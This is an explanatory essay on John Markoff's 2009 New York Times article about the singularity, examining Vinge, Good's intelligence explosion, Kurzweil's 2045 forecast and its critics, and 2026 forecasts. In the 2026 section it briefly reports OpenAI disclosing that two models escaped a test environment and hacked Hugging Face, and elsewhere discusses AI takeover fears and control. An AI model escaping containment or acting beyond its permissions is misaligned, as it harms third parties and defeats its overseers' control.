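# "The Coming Superbrain": John Markoff's 2009 New York Times Article on the Singularity

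## What the article said in May 2009

John Markoff's *The Coming Superbrain* (2009) is a newspaper essay about the idea that machines will soon become more intelligent than people. The New York Times put it online on 23 May 2009 and printed it the next day on the front page of Week in Review, its Sunday section of news analysis. In 23 short paragraphs, Markoff describes the idea's many believers in Silicon Valley, the inventor who did most to promote it, the people who laughed at it and a few who thought it dangerous. He ends by suggesting that his own generation probably needn't worry.

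Markoff had by then reported on computing for most of his working life. According to Stanford HAI's *John Markoff*, a profile by the university's AI institute, he grew up in Palo Alto, took a master's degree in sociology and worked for the computer magazines InfoWorld and Byte and for the San Francisco Examiner. The Times hired him in March 1988 as its national computer writer. His books before 2009 included two about computer outlaws and *What the Dormouse Said*, on how the counterculture of the 1960s shaped the personal computer industry. Like that last book, the 2009 essay is partly about local culture, and it is concerned as much with what Silicon Valley believed as with whether the belief was true. Its dateline is Mountain View, California, and Markoff writes as a local: the thesis has struck a chord "here in Silicon Valley", the sceptics belong to "the engineering culture here", and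 there is "a hot debate here" about where it will all end.

### The singularity and Moore's law

The singularity is the predicted point at which machines smarter than humans change the world faster or further than people can foresee, though authors define it differently. Markoff takes the name from a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an online copy of that paper, describes a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The science journalist Carl Zimmer explains in *Can You Live Forever?* that astrophysicists were already using the word for a place where the ordinary rules of gravity break down. In the usual account of how the singularity would happen, people build a machine that designs machines better than they can. That machine can then design a better one still, and progress no longer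 depends on the speed of human thought.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a computer's work) on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Repeated doubling soon produces larger numbers than people expect. Ten doublings multiply the starting number by 1,024, and thirty, which take sixty years at this rate, multiply it by a little over a billion. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor at the centre of Markoff's essay, liked to point out that thirty ordinary steps get you to 30, while thirty exponential ones get you to a billion. Zimmer heard him make this comparison at a conference in New York in 2009. Kurzweil also claimed that intelligence will follow, which Moore's law doesn't establish because it concerns only the number of components on a chip.

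### From Skynet to "Life's not fair"

Markoff's first paragraph is about Skynet, the villain of *Terminator Salvation*, which had just opened in cinemas. Skynet is a military research project that becomes self-aware and decides to destroy humanity. Markoff then turns to an earlier short story on the same theme, Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which a worldwide telephone network begins to act like a newborn baby and wrecks financial, transport and military systems.

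Markoff calls Clarke's story prescient but misdates it to 1961. It appeared in *Playboy* in January 1964, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the magazine. The entry also says that reading the story gave Tim Berners-Lee, who went on to invent the World Wide Web, one of the early ideas for the Internet. If so, the story helped a little to bring about the connected world it predicted.

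In the third paragraph, Markoff writes that artificial intelligence is "back in fashion", with serious attention from NASA, Google and start-ups that are building search engines, machines that listen and machines that walk. Now that the field was respectable again, people were once more asking whether computers would overtake them, and how quickly. Markoff also introduces Vinge, who claimed that accelerating technological progress had brought the world to the brink of a change as great as the arrival of human beings.

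Markoff credits Vinge's 1993 paper with naming the idea, but Vinge himself had already used the word in a 1983 article in Omni magazine, which is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Vinge did not claim to be the first. In the 1993 paper, he repeats the mathematician Stan Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, talked of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

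Markoff next distinguishes the AI of 2009 from the AI that believers in the Singularity predicted. Existing machines could already see, hear, answer questions and draw inferences. The predicted machines would be self-aware and superhuman, able to design better computers and robots faster than people can.

Markoff calls these believers "Singulatarians", a misspelling of the movement's word, "Singularitarians". *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, derives the word from "Singularity" plus "arian". According to a page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Mark Plus coined the word and gave Yudkowsky ownership of it at his request. Yudkowsky then narrowed its meaning to activists who worked to bring about a singularity for the good of humanity as a whole. Markoff uses his version for anyone who expects a singularity.

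Two paragraphs on Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, explain why engineers found all this plausible. A generation of them had come to believe deeply in exponential change. Markoff points out that Moore's law is "not a law of physics" but a description of how fast an industry has moved.

The next four paragraphs are about Kurzweil, the longest stretch on any one person. He had built reading machines for the blind and music synthesizers before turning to forecasting, and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* extended Moore's law well beyond processing power. Markoff reports Kurzweil's prediction that "post-human evolution" would arrive in 2045 and that machines would then take over the process of invention. He also reports Kurzweil's hope that uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind into a computer, would make a kind of immortality possible within Kurzweil's own lifetime. Kurzweil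 had become, he writes, "a one-man marketing machine for the concept of post-humanism".

Markoff then turns to the critics. Unnamed "hard-nosed technologists" compare belief in the Singularity to a new religion. The best-known jibe, "the Rapture of the nerds", comes from the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod and refers to the evangelical belief that God will lift the faithful up to heaven. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, observes that people who predict a utopia always expect it to arrive before they die. Markoff adds that Kelly was himself working on a book about a "global brain" that might emerge from the planet's connected computers, though Kelly declined to say when.

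The article turns to the risks in its fifteenth paragraph. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in Wired in 2000 that people were more likely to destroy themselves with their technology than to build a utopia with it. He tells Markoff that he has not changed his mind: "I think a catastrophe is more likely." Markoff asks whether the new machines will be the "machines of loving grace" of a Richard Brautigan poem, a phrase Markoff later used as a book title, or something closer to the Terminator. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, expects the question of whether to build such intellects to become "the dominant political question of the century", and his book *The Artilect War* argues that the dispute will probably end in a global war. The article then gives one sentence to Yudkowsky's proposal for "friendly artificial intelligence", a branch of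 engineering meant to keep future machines from becoming our masters.

The article ends with four paragraphs of reassurance, beginning with "Nevertheless". Markoff writes that this generation is "perhaps unlikely to need to rush to the barricades", because AI has a record of missed deadlines. In 1964 researchers at Stanford told their backers in the Pentagon that an intelligent machine was about a decade away. Twenty years later a crop of AI start-ups collapsed, in what became known as the AI winter. The forecaster Paul Saffo says, "never mistake a clear view for a short distance". In the closing quotation, the roboticist Gary Bradski says that Kurzweil will probably die, along with everyone else, not long before the great dawn, and adds that "Life's not fair."

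The ending suits a newspaper piece, but it is a weak answer to the five paragraphs before "Nevertheless". Markoff reassures readers only by citing old forecasts that had failed, and he says nothing about what the machines of 2009 could or could not do. Showing that forecasters got the timing wrong also doesn't address the concerns of Joy or de Garis, who worried about what would happen once the technology arrived. A reader could accept all of the last four paragraphs and still think the danger was real but further off.

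### Who speaks and who does not

Markoff gives Kurzweil the most attention but never quotes him directly. He describes Kurzweil's book, films and hopes, and quotes his school's mission statement. Vinge appears only through phrases from his paper. Markoff quotes full sentences only from Kelly, who teases; Joy and de Garis, who are pessimistic; Saffo, a forecaster who urges patience; and Bradski, who jokes. He paraphrases Yudkowsky, the only person in the article with a proposal for making such machines safe.

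Markoff also doesn't quote any university AI researcher as a critic. He mentions John McCarthy of Stanford, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", only as part of the history. The doubts come from a novelist, a magazine editor, a forecaster, a Silicon Valley roboticist and some unnamed engineers. Readers could learn from them that clever people found the singularity funny, or suspiciously like a religion, but not whether specialists thought the reasoning failed, or at which step.

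Mike Palij of New York University recommended the essay to a mailing list as an attempt at a balanced view of researchers' hopes and fears. For "a more complete treatment", he suggested *Artificial Dreams*, a book by Hamid Ekbia that disagrees with Kurzweil on several points. Markoff left out roughly this kind of criticism, though it was not hard to find. After attending the Singularity Summit in New York later in 2009, Zimmer visited scientists who worked on the kinds of technology that Kurzweil was counting on. None of them took Kurzweil's own vision seriously, but they were willing to discuss it, and one neuroscientist complained that some people were "way too quick to pooh-pooh the idea". Markoff may have left such views out because he had much less room than Zimmer.

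Much of the essay's debate between the hopeful and the fearful also took place within one small circle, though a reader could not tell. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, and Zimmer names Kurzweil as a director of the same organisation. IMDb lists de Garis in the cast of *Transcendent Man*, the documentary about Kurzweil that Markoff mentions, which may be how Markoff found him.

### Why it appeared that spring

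The most obvious occasion for Markoff's essay was the *Terminator* film, which other writers also used. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, opened an opinion piece with the film one day before Markoff's essay went online, and used it to discuss real trends in military technology. A week later, the blogger Deric Bownds (2009), in *The coming superbrain*, called Markoff's essay timely because of the film. Bownds focused on the prospect of machines aware of their own internal states, which belongs more to the *Terminator* half of the subject than to the Kurzweil half.

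The second occasion was the film *Transcendent Man*, for which the director, Barry Ptolemy, had followed Kurzweil around with a camera. It premiered in New York that April. The Tribeca Film Festival's page for it lists a screening on 28 April, followed by a conversation between Ptolemy, Kurzweil and the radio journalist Robert Krulwich. Few of Markoff's readers can have seen the film, since it was not generally released in the United States until 2011.

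The third was Singularity University, due to open in June. Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private spaceflight and chairman of the X Prize Foundation, got the idea from reading *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. He and Kurzweil founded the school together, and Kurzweil announced it in February 2009 at the TED conference in California. Pae (2009) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* that Google was a sponsor from the start.

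NASA was less involved than it appeared. Markoff lists the agency first among those giving AI serious attention but doesn't explain what that attention consisted of. NASA was mainly Singularity University's landlord. In February 2009, NASA (2009) announced a lease for the school at its Ames Research Center and named the center's director, Pete Worden, among the founders. The agency later clarified that Worden had hosted the founding conference on 20 September 2008 and offered advice, but that no NASA employee had a role in running the school or a financial interest in it.

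Singularity University's first summer programme lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000. In *Founding of the Singularity University* (HuffPost, 2009), Diamandis counted 40 students from 13 nations and named Google and ePlanet Ventures as corporate founders. The students watched *Transcendent Man* in their first week. Despite the school's name, AI and robotics made up only one of its ten fields of study, alongside subjects such as energy, law and finance. The students' main project was to design something that could improve the lives of a billion people within a decade.

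The school began as a nonprofit and became a for-profit company, Singularity Education Group, in 2013. Google later cut its funding for the summer programme. The chief executive, Nail (2018), attributed this to the school's own decision to postpone and redesign the programme in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*. The company left the NASA site in 2019. It now sells executive courses and consultancy, and is not accredited as a university.

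## The singularity claims it reported

Markoff reports at least five claims about the singularity but presents them as one idea. Vinge claimed that minds greater than ours would make the future unpredictable. The mathematician I. J. Good claimed that a machine able to design better machines would start a runaway cycle of improvement. Kurzweil claimed that he could use exponential trends to date the change, and that people would be able to move their minds into computers. Clarke and Kelly imagined a network becoming intelligent without anyone designing it to. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and they have fared differently since 2009.

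### Vinge's claim about prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for decades, so he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

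Markoff's essay attributes this change to accelerating progress, which isn't quite what Vinge argued. Vinge opens with acceleration, but gives "the precise cause" of the change as the coming creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He uses acceleration mainly as evidence about timing, basing his window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also considered the possibility that progress could keep accelerating without producing any superhuman mind, and thought this would bring a glut of technical riches, not a singularity.

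Vinge argued by analogy that people could not predict the future once greater minds existed. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection, which works through trial and error in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and that our models of the future would then be useless. He said science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

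Markoff defines the singularity in terms of machines, but Vinge listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a pure AI.

The claim that nothing beyond that point is predictable goes too far. A chess player can expect to lose to a computer without being able to predict its moves. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, an online collection of responses, pointed out that superhuman minds would still have to obey the laws of physics and wouldn't travel faster than light. Vinge himself went on to speculate about what such minds would be like.

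### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so this machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

In May, Markoff attributed the idea of this process to the "Singulatarians" in general, without naming Good. He named Good that July, in a passage that the magazine Commonweal quoted.

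I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. He also claimed that human survival depended on building one early, according to extracts collected by organism.earth. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil quotes the passage in his 2005 book but stops just before that condition.

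Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises imply only that the machine could design a better one, not how much better or how quickly. Suppose that each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in total, counting the first, and then the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. Yudkowsky made the same point by comparing the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission causes more than one other on average. Whether *k* is above one for AI research is an empirical question, because the remaining problems may get harder as fast as the researchers get better.

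### Yudkowsky's three schools

In September 2007 the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, published an essay by Yudkowsky that sorted these ideas into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions | Kurzweil, John Smart |
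| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange | The future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The feedback surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the world of 2099. That forecast is worthless if nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, and it will greatly underestimate progress if those minds speed up research.

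Each of the core claims could also be true without the others. Computers could get cheaper for a century without anyone learning how to make them think. An intelligence explosion could happen after hardware stopped improving, if AI systems kept finding better software. And biologists might produce superhuman people without help from intelligent machines.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste", and Markoff's two main paragraphs on Kurzweil are a good example. Markoff describes Kurzweil as dating post-human evolution "with great precision", with machines taking over invention and "unpredictable" consequences. But Kurzweil didn't think the consequences were unpredictable. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) maintained that people could already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. Kurzweil also expected civilisation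 to remain human, because people would merge with their machines. Markoff mentions "cyborg humans" in passing, but "post-human" is closer to Vinge's vocabulary than to Kurzweil's.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil's argument has three premises: computing power per dollar grows exponentially, enough computing power makes human-level AI possible, and such AI then takes over invention.

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by how much computing speed $1,000 bought. That speed had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s and about every year by 2001. Moore's law covered only the latest part of this history. Kurzweil counted four earlier technologies, from electromechanical calculators to single transistors, and said that each had improved quickly and then levelled off as another replaced it. He expected Moore's law itself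 to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had risen a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in 25 years, which would take 30 doublings, or one every ten months.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the 36 years from 2009 to 2045, doubling every two years gives 18 doublings, or about 262,000 times as much computing per dollar, while doubling every 18 months gives 24, or about 17 million times as much.

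Neither rate would have been enough for Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. With the world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, a year's new machines would then perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly his estimate for all human brains. He didn't count this as the singularity because it wasn't yet a profound expansion of intelligence. He chose 2045 because he calculated that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all living brains.

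Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in 12 to 15 years requires doubling every five or six months. At a steady doubling every year, computing would not reach Kurzweil's threshold until the early 2060s. His date therefore depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink, a much stronger assumption than the Moore's law Markoff explained to his readers. It also depends on what Kurzweil counted as profound. The "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth he wrote of has no fixed starting point, because where an exponential curve seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph.

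Kurzweil accepted that computing power alone would not produce intelligence, calling sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He estimated the computing needed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He pointed out that even a large error would shift his dates by relatively few years. For instance, if the estimate were a thousand times too low, correcting it would add ten doublings. A minority at a 1992 workshop that Vinge described feared a much larger gap, of perhaps ten orders of magnitude, which would take 33 doublings to close.

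Kurzweil favoured copying the software from the brain. Scanners, and later robots the size of blood cells, would record how its regions work so that engineers could reproduce them. A few weeks before Markoff's essay, the neuroscientists Aamodt and Wang (2009) objected in *Computers vs. Brains* that Kurzweil neglected key differences between brains and computers. Kurzweil also described another route in 2001, in which neural networks would learn by reading all of the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s. That date was too early, but the method is much closer than brain scanning to how companies built the large language models of the 2020s.

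Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and the singularity are hard to reconcile with his premise that machines able to do engineering would work far faster than people, share what they learned instantly and redesign their own software. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that a judge couldn't tell it from a person. If such machines could then improve computers, it is odd that computing should follow a trend extrapolated from the twentieth century for another sixteen years. Good's argument implies that the singularity should come soon after 2029, unless progress depends on things that clever machines can't speed up, such as building factories.

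Markoff gives the forecast for 2045 but leaves out the one for 2029. The 2029 forecast was more useful to his readers because it was only twenty years away and described something people could test. It would also have made his ending less comfortable, since many readers could expect to live to see whether it came true.

### Did Moore's law stall?

Six years later, Markoff disputed the first premise himself. In *The Next Wave*, an interview with the website Edge, Markoff (2015) said that he had "suddenly discovered it was over", meaning the exponential improvement of computer chips. He said Moore's law had at least "clearly paused", because the price of a transistor had stopped falling in the previous two years. He acknowledged that Kurzweil might be right to expect a new technology to take over from silicon, but saw no sign of it. He predicted that the world of 2045 would look more like 2015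 than people thought.

This was a serious objection, and Vinge had anticipated it. He wrote in 1993 that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Kurzweil could reply that he had also forecast the end of Moore's law, and that the price of a transistor isn't the same as the price of a useful calculation. He had also allowed for specialized hardware, which he thought could do neural network calculations at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary processors.

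Markoff's argument left out spending. Even if prices don't fall, a company that spends ten times as much gets ten times the computing. In August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed total capital spending on AI of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026). Even spread over ten years, that is a trillion dollars a year, the amount Kurzweil had assumed for all computing by 2030. The figure is a forecast, though, and some of the money will go to buildings and power.

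Spending can't replace cheaper computing for long. Raising spending another thousandfold from a trillion dollars a year would cost several times the output of the world economy, and would supply only ten of the 30 doublings that Kurzweil needed between the early 2030s and 2045. The spending boom is evidence against Markoff's claim that the slowdown in chips would hold AI back, but it gives much less support to Kurzweil's date of 2045.

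### Uploading and the global brain

Markoff writes only that uploading would happen "somehow", but Kurzweil described it as scanning all the important details of a brain and recreating them on a sufficiently powerful computer, capturing the person's personality, memory and skills. He estimated that this would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more than ordinary human-level AI, because the copy must preserve the details of one particular brain. He considered the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading. To test the copy, a judge who knew the person would try to tell it apart from the original.

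Kurzweil acknowledged that passing that test wouldn't settle whether the copy was the same person, especially if the original was still alive. He put more weight on a gradual version that Markoff leaves out, in which people add artificial parts to their brains until the biological part hardly matters. Both versions require that a mind can run on a computer, but superhuman AI doesn't require uploading, so it could arrive without anyone escaping death.

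The idea of a network that wakes up needs the least technology and has the weakest argument. Markoff describes Clarke's telephone network and Kelly's global brain without explaining why connecting machines should produce a mind. Vinge's version is more plausible because it relies on people becoming more capable together, which doesn't require a machine to wake up. He thought the internet and its users together might bring about the singularity before anything else did. His example was computer administrators solving one another's problems on Usenet, an early discussion network.

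Kelly, too, had mixed views of Kurzweil. His praise appears at the front of *The Singularity Is Near*, along with a more guarded endorsement from Joy.

### The claims in 2026

Kurzweil has repeatedly given 2029 as the year AI will be able to do everything a person can, and he still expects the singularity in 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter that shares its title with Markoff's book. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

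Two University of Sydney academics, Riemer and Peter (2026), disagreed in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argued that a language model can't make itself smarter, because its internal settings are fixed once training ends. A better model needs another training run, which people have to start. They also denied that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

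Neither objection refutes Good's argument. It doesn't require a machine to alter itself, only to design a better successor, and Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them. It also doesn't require intelligence to fall on a single scale, because Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. But that definition also counts against Altman, since no system had met it when he spoke.

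AI's contribution to AI research has nevertheless become large enough to change some forecasts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of his evidence came from METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The rest of his argument is essentially Good's, that once AI can do AI research, a great deal of progress happens in a single year.

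One reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing of the kind. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had himself long argued that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He thought it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

Other forecasters differ mainly over how soon the explosion might come. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published a week later by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029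 at more than half, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while for that year Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, eleven years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI but five years before his singularity.

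## The reasons for doubt and how they have held up

Markoff gave four reasons to doubt the singularity. The idea looked like a religion, its promoters expected it to arrive in time to save them, AI researchers had broken promises before, and distant things can look closer than they are. These are all doubts about the believers or their predicted dates, and they would still apply if the reasoning behind the singularity were sound.

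### The Rapture for nerds

MacLeod's joke was more than ten years old when Markoff used it, and the original wording was slightly different. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999) quoted it as "the Rapture for nerds" from MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, published in London in 1998.

MacLeod may not have invented it. The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross borrowed the phrase for the title of a book, and in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004) they said they had "nicked" it from MacLeod. But in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion of the book, Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere. Another participant, trying to show how old the phrase was, quoted Markoff's article. The comparison was familiar by the late 1990s. The technology magazine Red Herring (1999) opened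 a review of the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* with the Christian Rapture and a bumper sticker: "In the event of the Rapture, this car will be driverless."

The comparison with religion is roughly the argument that people have often expected a sudden event that would end history and defeat death, that they have always been wrong, and that belief in the singularity is similar and so probably wrong too. The similarity is a good reason for suspicion, since people check an argument less carefully when they long for its conclusion, but it doesn't prove the belief false. Parents prayed for centuries that smallpox would spare their children, and vaccination worked even though it was what they had hoped for. The comparison also fits Joy's fear of catastrophe, because religions have hells as well as heavens, so it can't be used to decide whether the hopeful or the frightened are right.

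Stross made a more useful version of the objection in *dude you broke the future* (2018). He suggested looking for places in the story where "and then a miracle happens" would fit. Those are missing steps in the argument, and anyone can check for them. In 2009 the largest missing step was how to get from a fast computer to an intelligent one.

Stross also argued that transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology through technology, has religious roots, tracing it to the Russian Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov and his disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. But Tsiolkovsky also derived the rocket equation, which is correct whatever inspired him to look for it.

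Some of the religious tone remains in 2026. Riemer and Peter reported that Altman told a podcast he had been waiting for this his "whole life". But people can now test many of the abilities they argue about. Uploading, the part of the story that most resembles salvation, is still only a proposal.

### Would it come in time?

Kelly's remark that utopias always arrive before their prophets die came from a theory he had published two years earlier in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. According to the post, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to upload their minds at about the time they would otherwise die. For a talk in 1993, she found everyone she could who had publicly predicted uploading and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that the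 years matched in every case.

Maes didn't write up the talk or keep her data, so Kelly and a researcher collected predictions of the singularity. In about half of the cases, the forecaster would live to see it, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. Although that is a weak result for such a generous assumption, Kelly proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

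Whether Kurzweil's predictions fit the law depends on how long one expects him to live. He was born in 1948, so he would be 97 in 2045, which is just within Kelly's limit of a hundred years but far past Maes's limit of seventy. His other dates fit better, since he would be 81 in 2029, when he expected human-level AI, and about 90 when he expected uploading.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the pattern on a larger scale. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of these predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, fell within five years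 of that date.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a version of the same data for a different test and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and their predicted wait for AI. If everyone expected AI at the end of a life of about eighty years, the predicted wait would shrink steadily with age, from fifty years for a thirty-year-old to ten for a seventy-year-old.

These results count against the idea that forecasters aim for the end of their own lives, but Kelly's quip was less specific. A forty-year-old who predicts AI in fifteen years expects to live to see it, yet that prediction counts against the law as Armstrong and Sotala tested it. Their data also covered human-level AI in general, while Kelly was talking about utopias. AI Impacts pointed out that wishful thinking should be strongest for inventions that might save the forecaster from death, such as uploading.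 Kelly may therefore have been right about Kurzweil's hopes of immortality but wrong about forecasts of AI.

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern that ought to worry forecasters more. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. One explanation is that a date about twenty years off is near enough to make the work sound important but too far away to embarrass forecasters during their careers. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was exactly twenty years away when Markoff wrote. But Kurzweil has kept that date as it has drawn closer, which someone protecting a reputation would avoid.

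Altman's recollection doesn't fit Kelly's pattern. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that a decade earlier he and his colleagues used to discuss superintelligence over lunch but didn't expect to see it themselves.

### The promise to the Pentagon

Markoff's main evidence that AI takes longer than predicted was the forecast from Stanford, but his accounts of it differ. In 2009 he attributed the forecast of about a decade to "the researchers" at McCarthy's new laboratory in 1964. In *When Is the Singularity?* (2016), he wrote that McCarthy himself made the promise in the early 1960s. In a May 2023 interview for Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic*, he dated the laboratory to 1962. He cited no document for the forecast in either article, so it is safer to treat the story as an anecdote than as a record of what McCarthy promised. The podcast also includes a recording of McCarthy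 from the late 1980s, saying that the field had made "somewhat less progress than I hoped".

Markoff dates the AI winter to 1984, which is too early. Armstrong and Sotala place it in the eighties and nineties. In 1984 it was still mainly a fear. At that year's AAAI conference, Drew McDermott asked a panel to imagine that within five years the start-ups would go broke and the funding would dry up. The market for specialised AI computers did not collapse until 1987.

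These corrections don't weaken Markoff's general point, since AI researchers had plainly been too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Those predictions had placed AI about as far in the future as newer ones did, which suggests that later forecasters were guessing in the same way.

But a list of failed forecasts is a biased sample. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be proved wrong only by being too early. A 1970 prediction that it would take 300 years could not have been proved wrong by 2009, however bad the reasoning behind it. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI, which means allowing for earlier arrivals as well as later ones, whereas Markoff used the history of failed forecasts only to reassure readers.

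Sceptics had no better claim to know the date. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* summarises a later paper with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The case studies include Kurzweil and two famous critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. The paper found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. The second finding modestly supports Kurzweil's use of graphs, even if his assumptions were doubtful.

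The industry has not had another winter since Markoff wrote, though the scale of its spending in 2026 would make one expensive.

### A clear view and a short distance

Saffo's warning applies to anyone who forecasts from a trend line. A forecaster can see where a technology is heading and still badly underestimate how long the remaining work will take, as people who in 2009 saw driverless cars coming later found. The warning is good advice about dates, but it assumes that the technology will eventually arrive.

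Bradski concedes even more in his joke. Kurzweil was 61 when the article appeared, and an American man of that age could expect to live about another twenty years. If he was going to die "not too long before" the great dawn, it would come in the 2030s or soon after. Taken literally, the joke means that Bradski, the sceptic who got the last word, agreed with Kurzweil to within a decade or so. Markoff introduces the joke by imagining that the digerati might turn out to be "the generation before the generation that lives to see the singularity", which also assumes that somebody will see it.

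Seventeen years later, Saffo's caution has held up, since nobody has built a machine that meets Good's definition. But the range of serious estimates has moved much closer to the present. Even Erdil, who expects slower progress than most forecasters, puts full automation around 2040.

### The technical objection Markoff left out

Markoff included no technical reason to doubt that the singularity would happen, though the Times had published a column on the subject that spring. In it, Aamodt and Wang argued that the differences between brains and computers made Kurzweil's prediction "unlikely to come true". They also noted that people have always compared the brain to the most advanced machine of the day, which was once the telephone switchboard.

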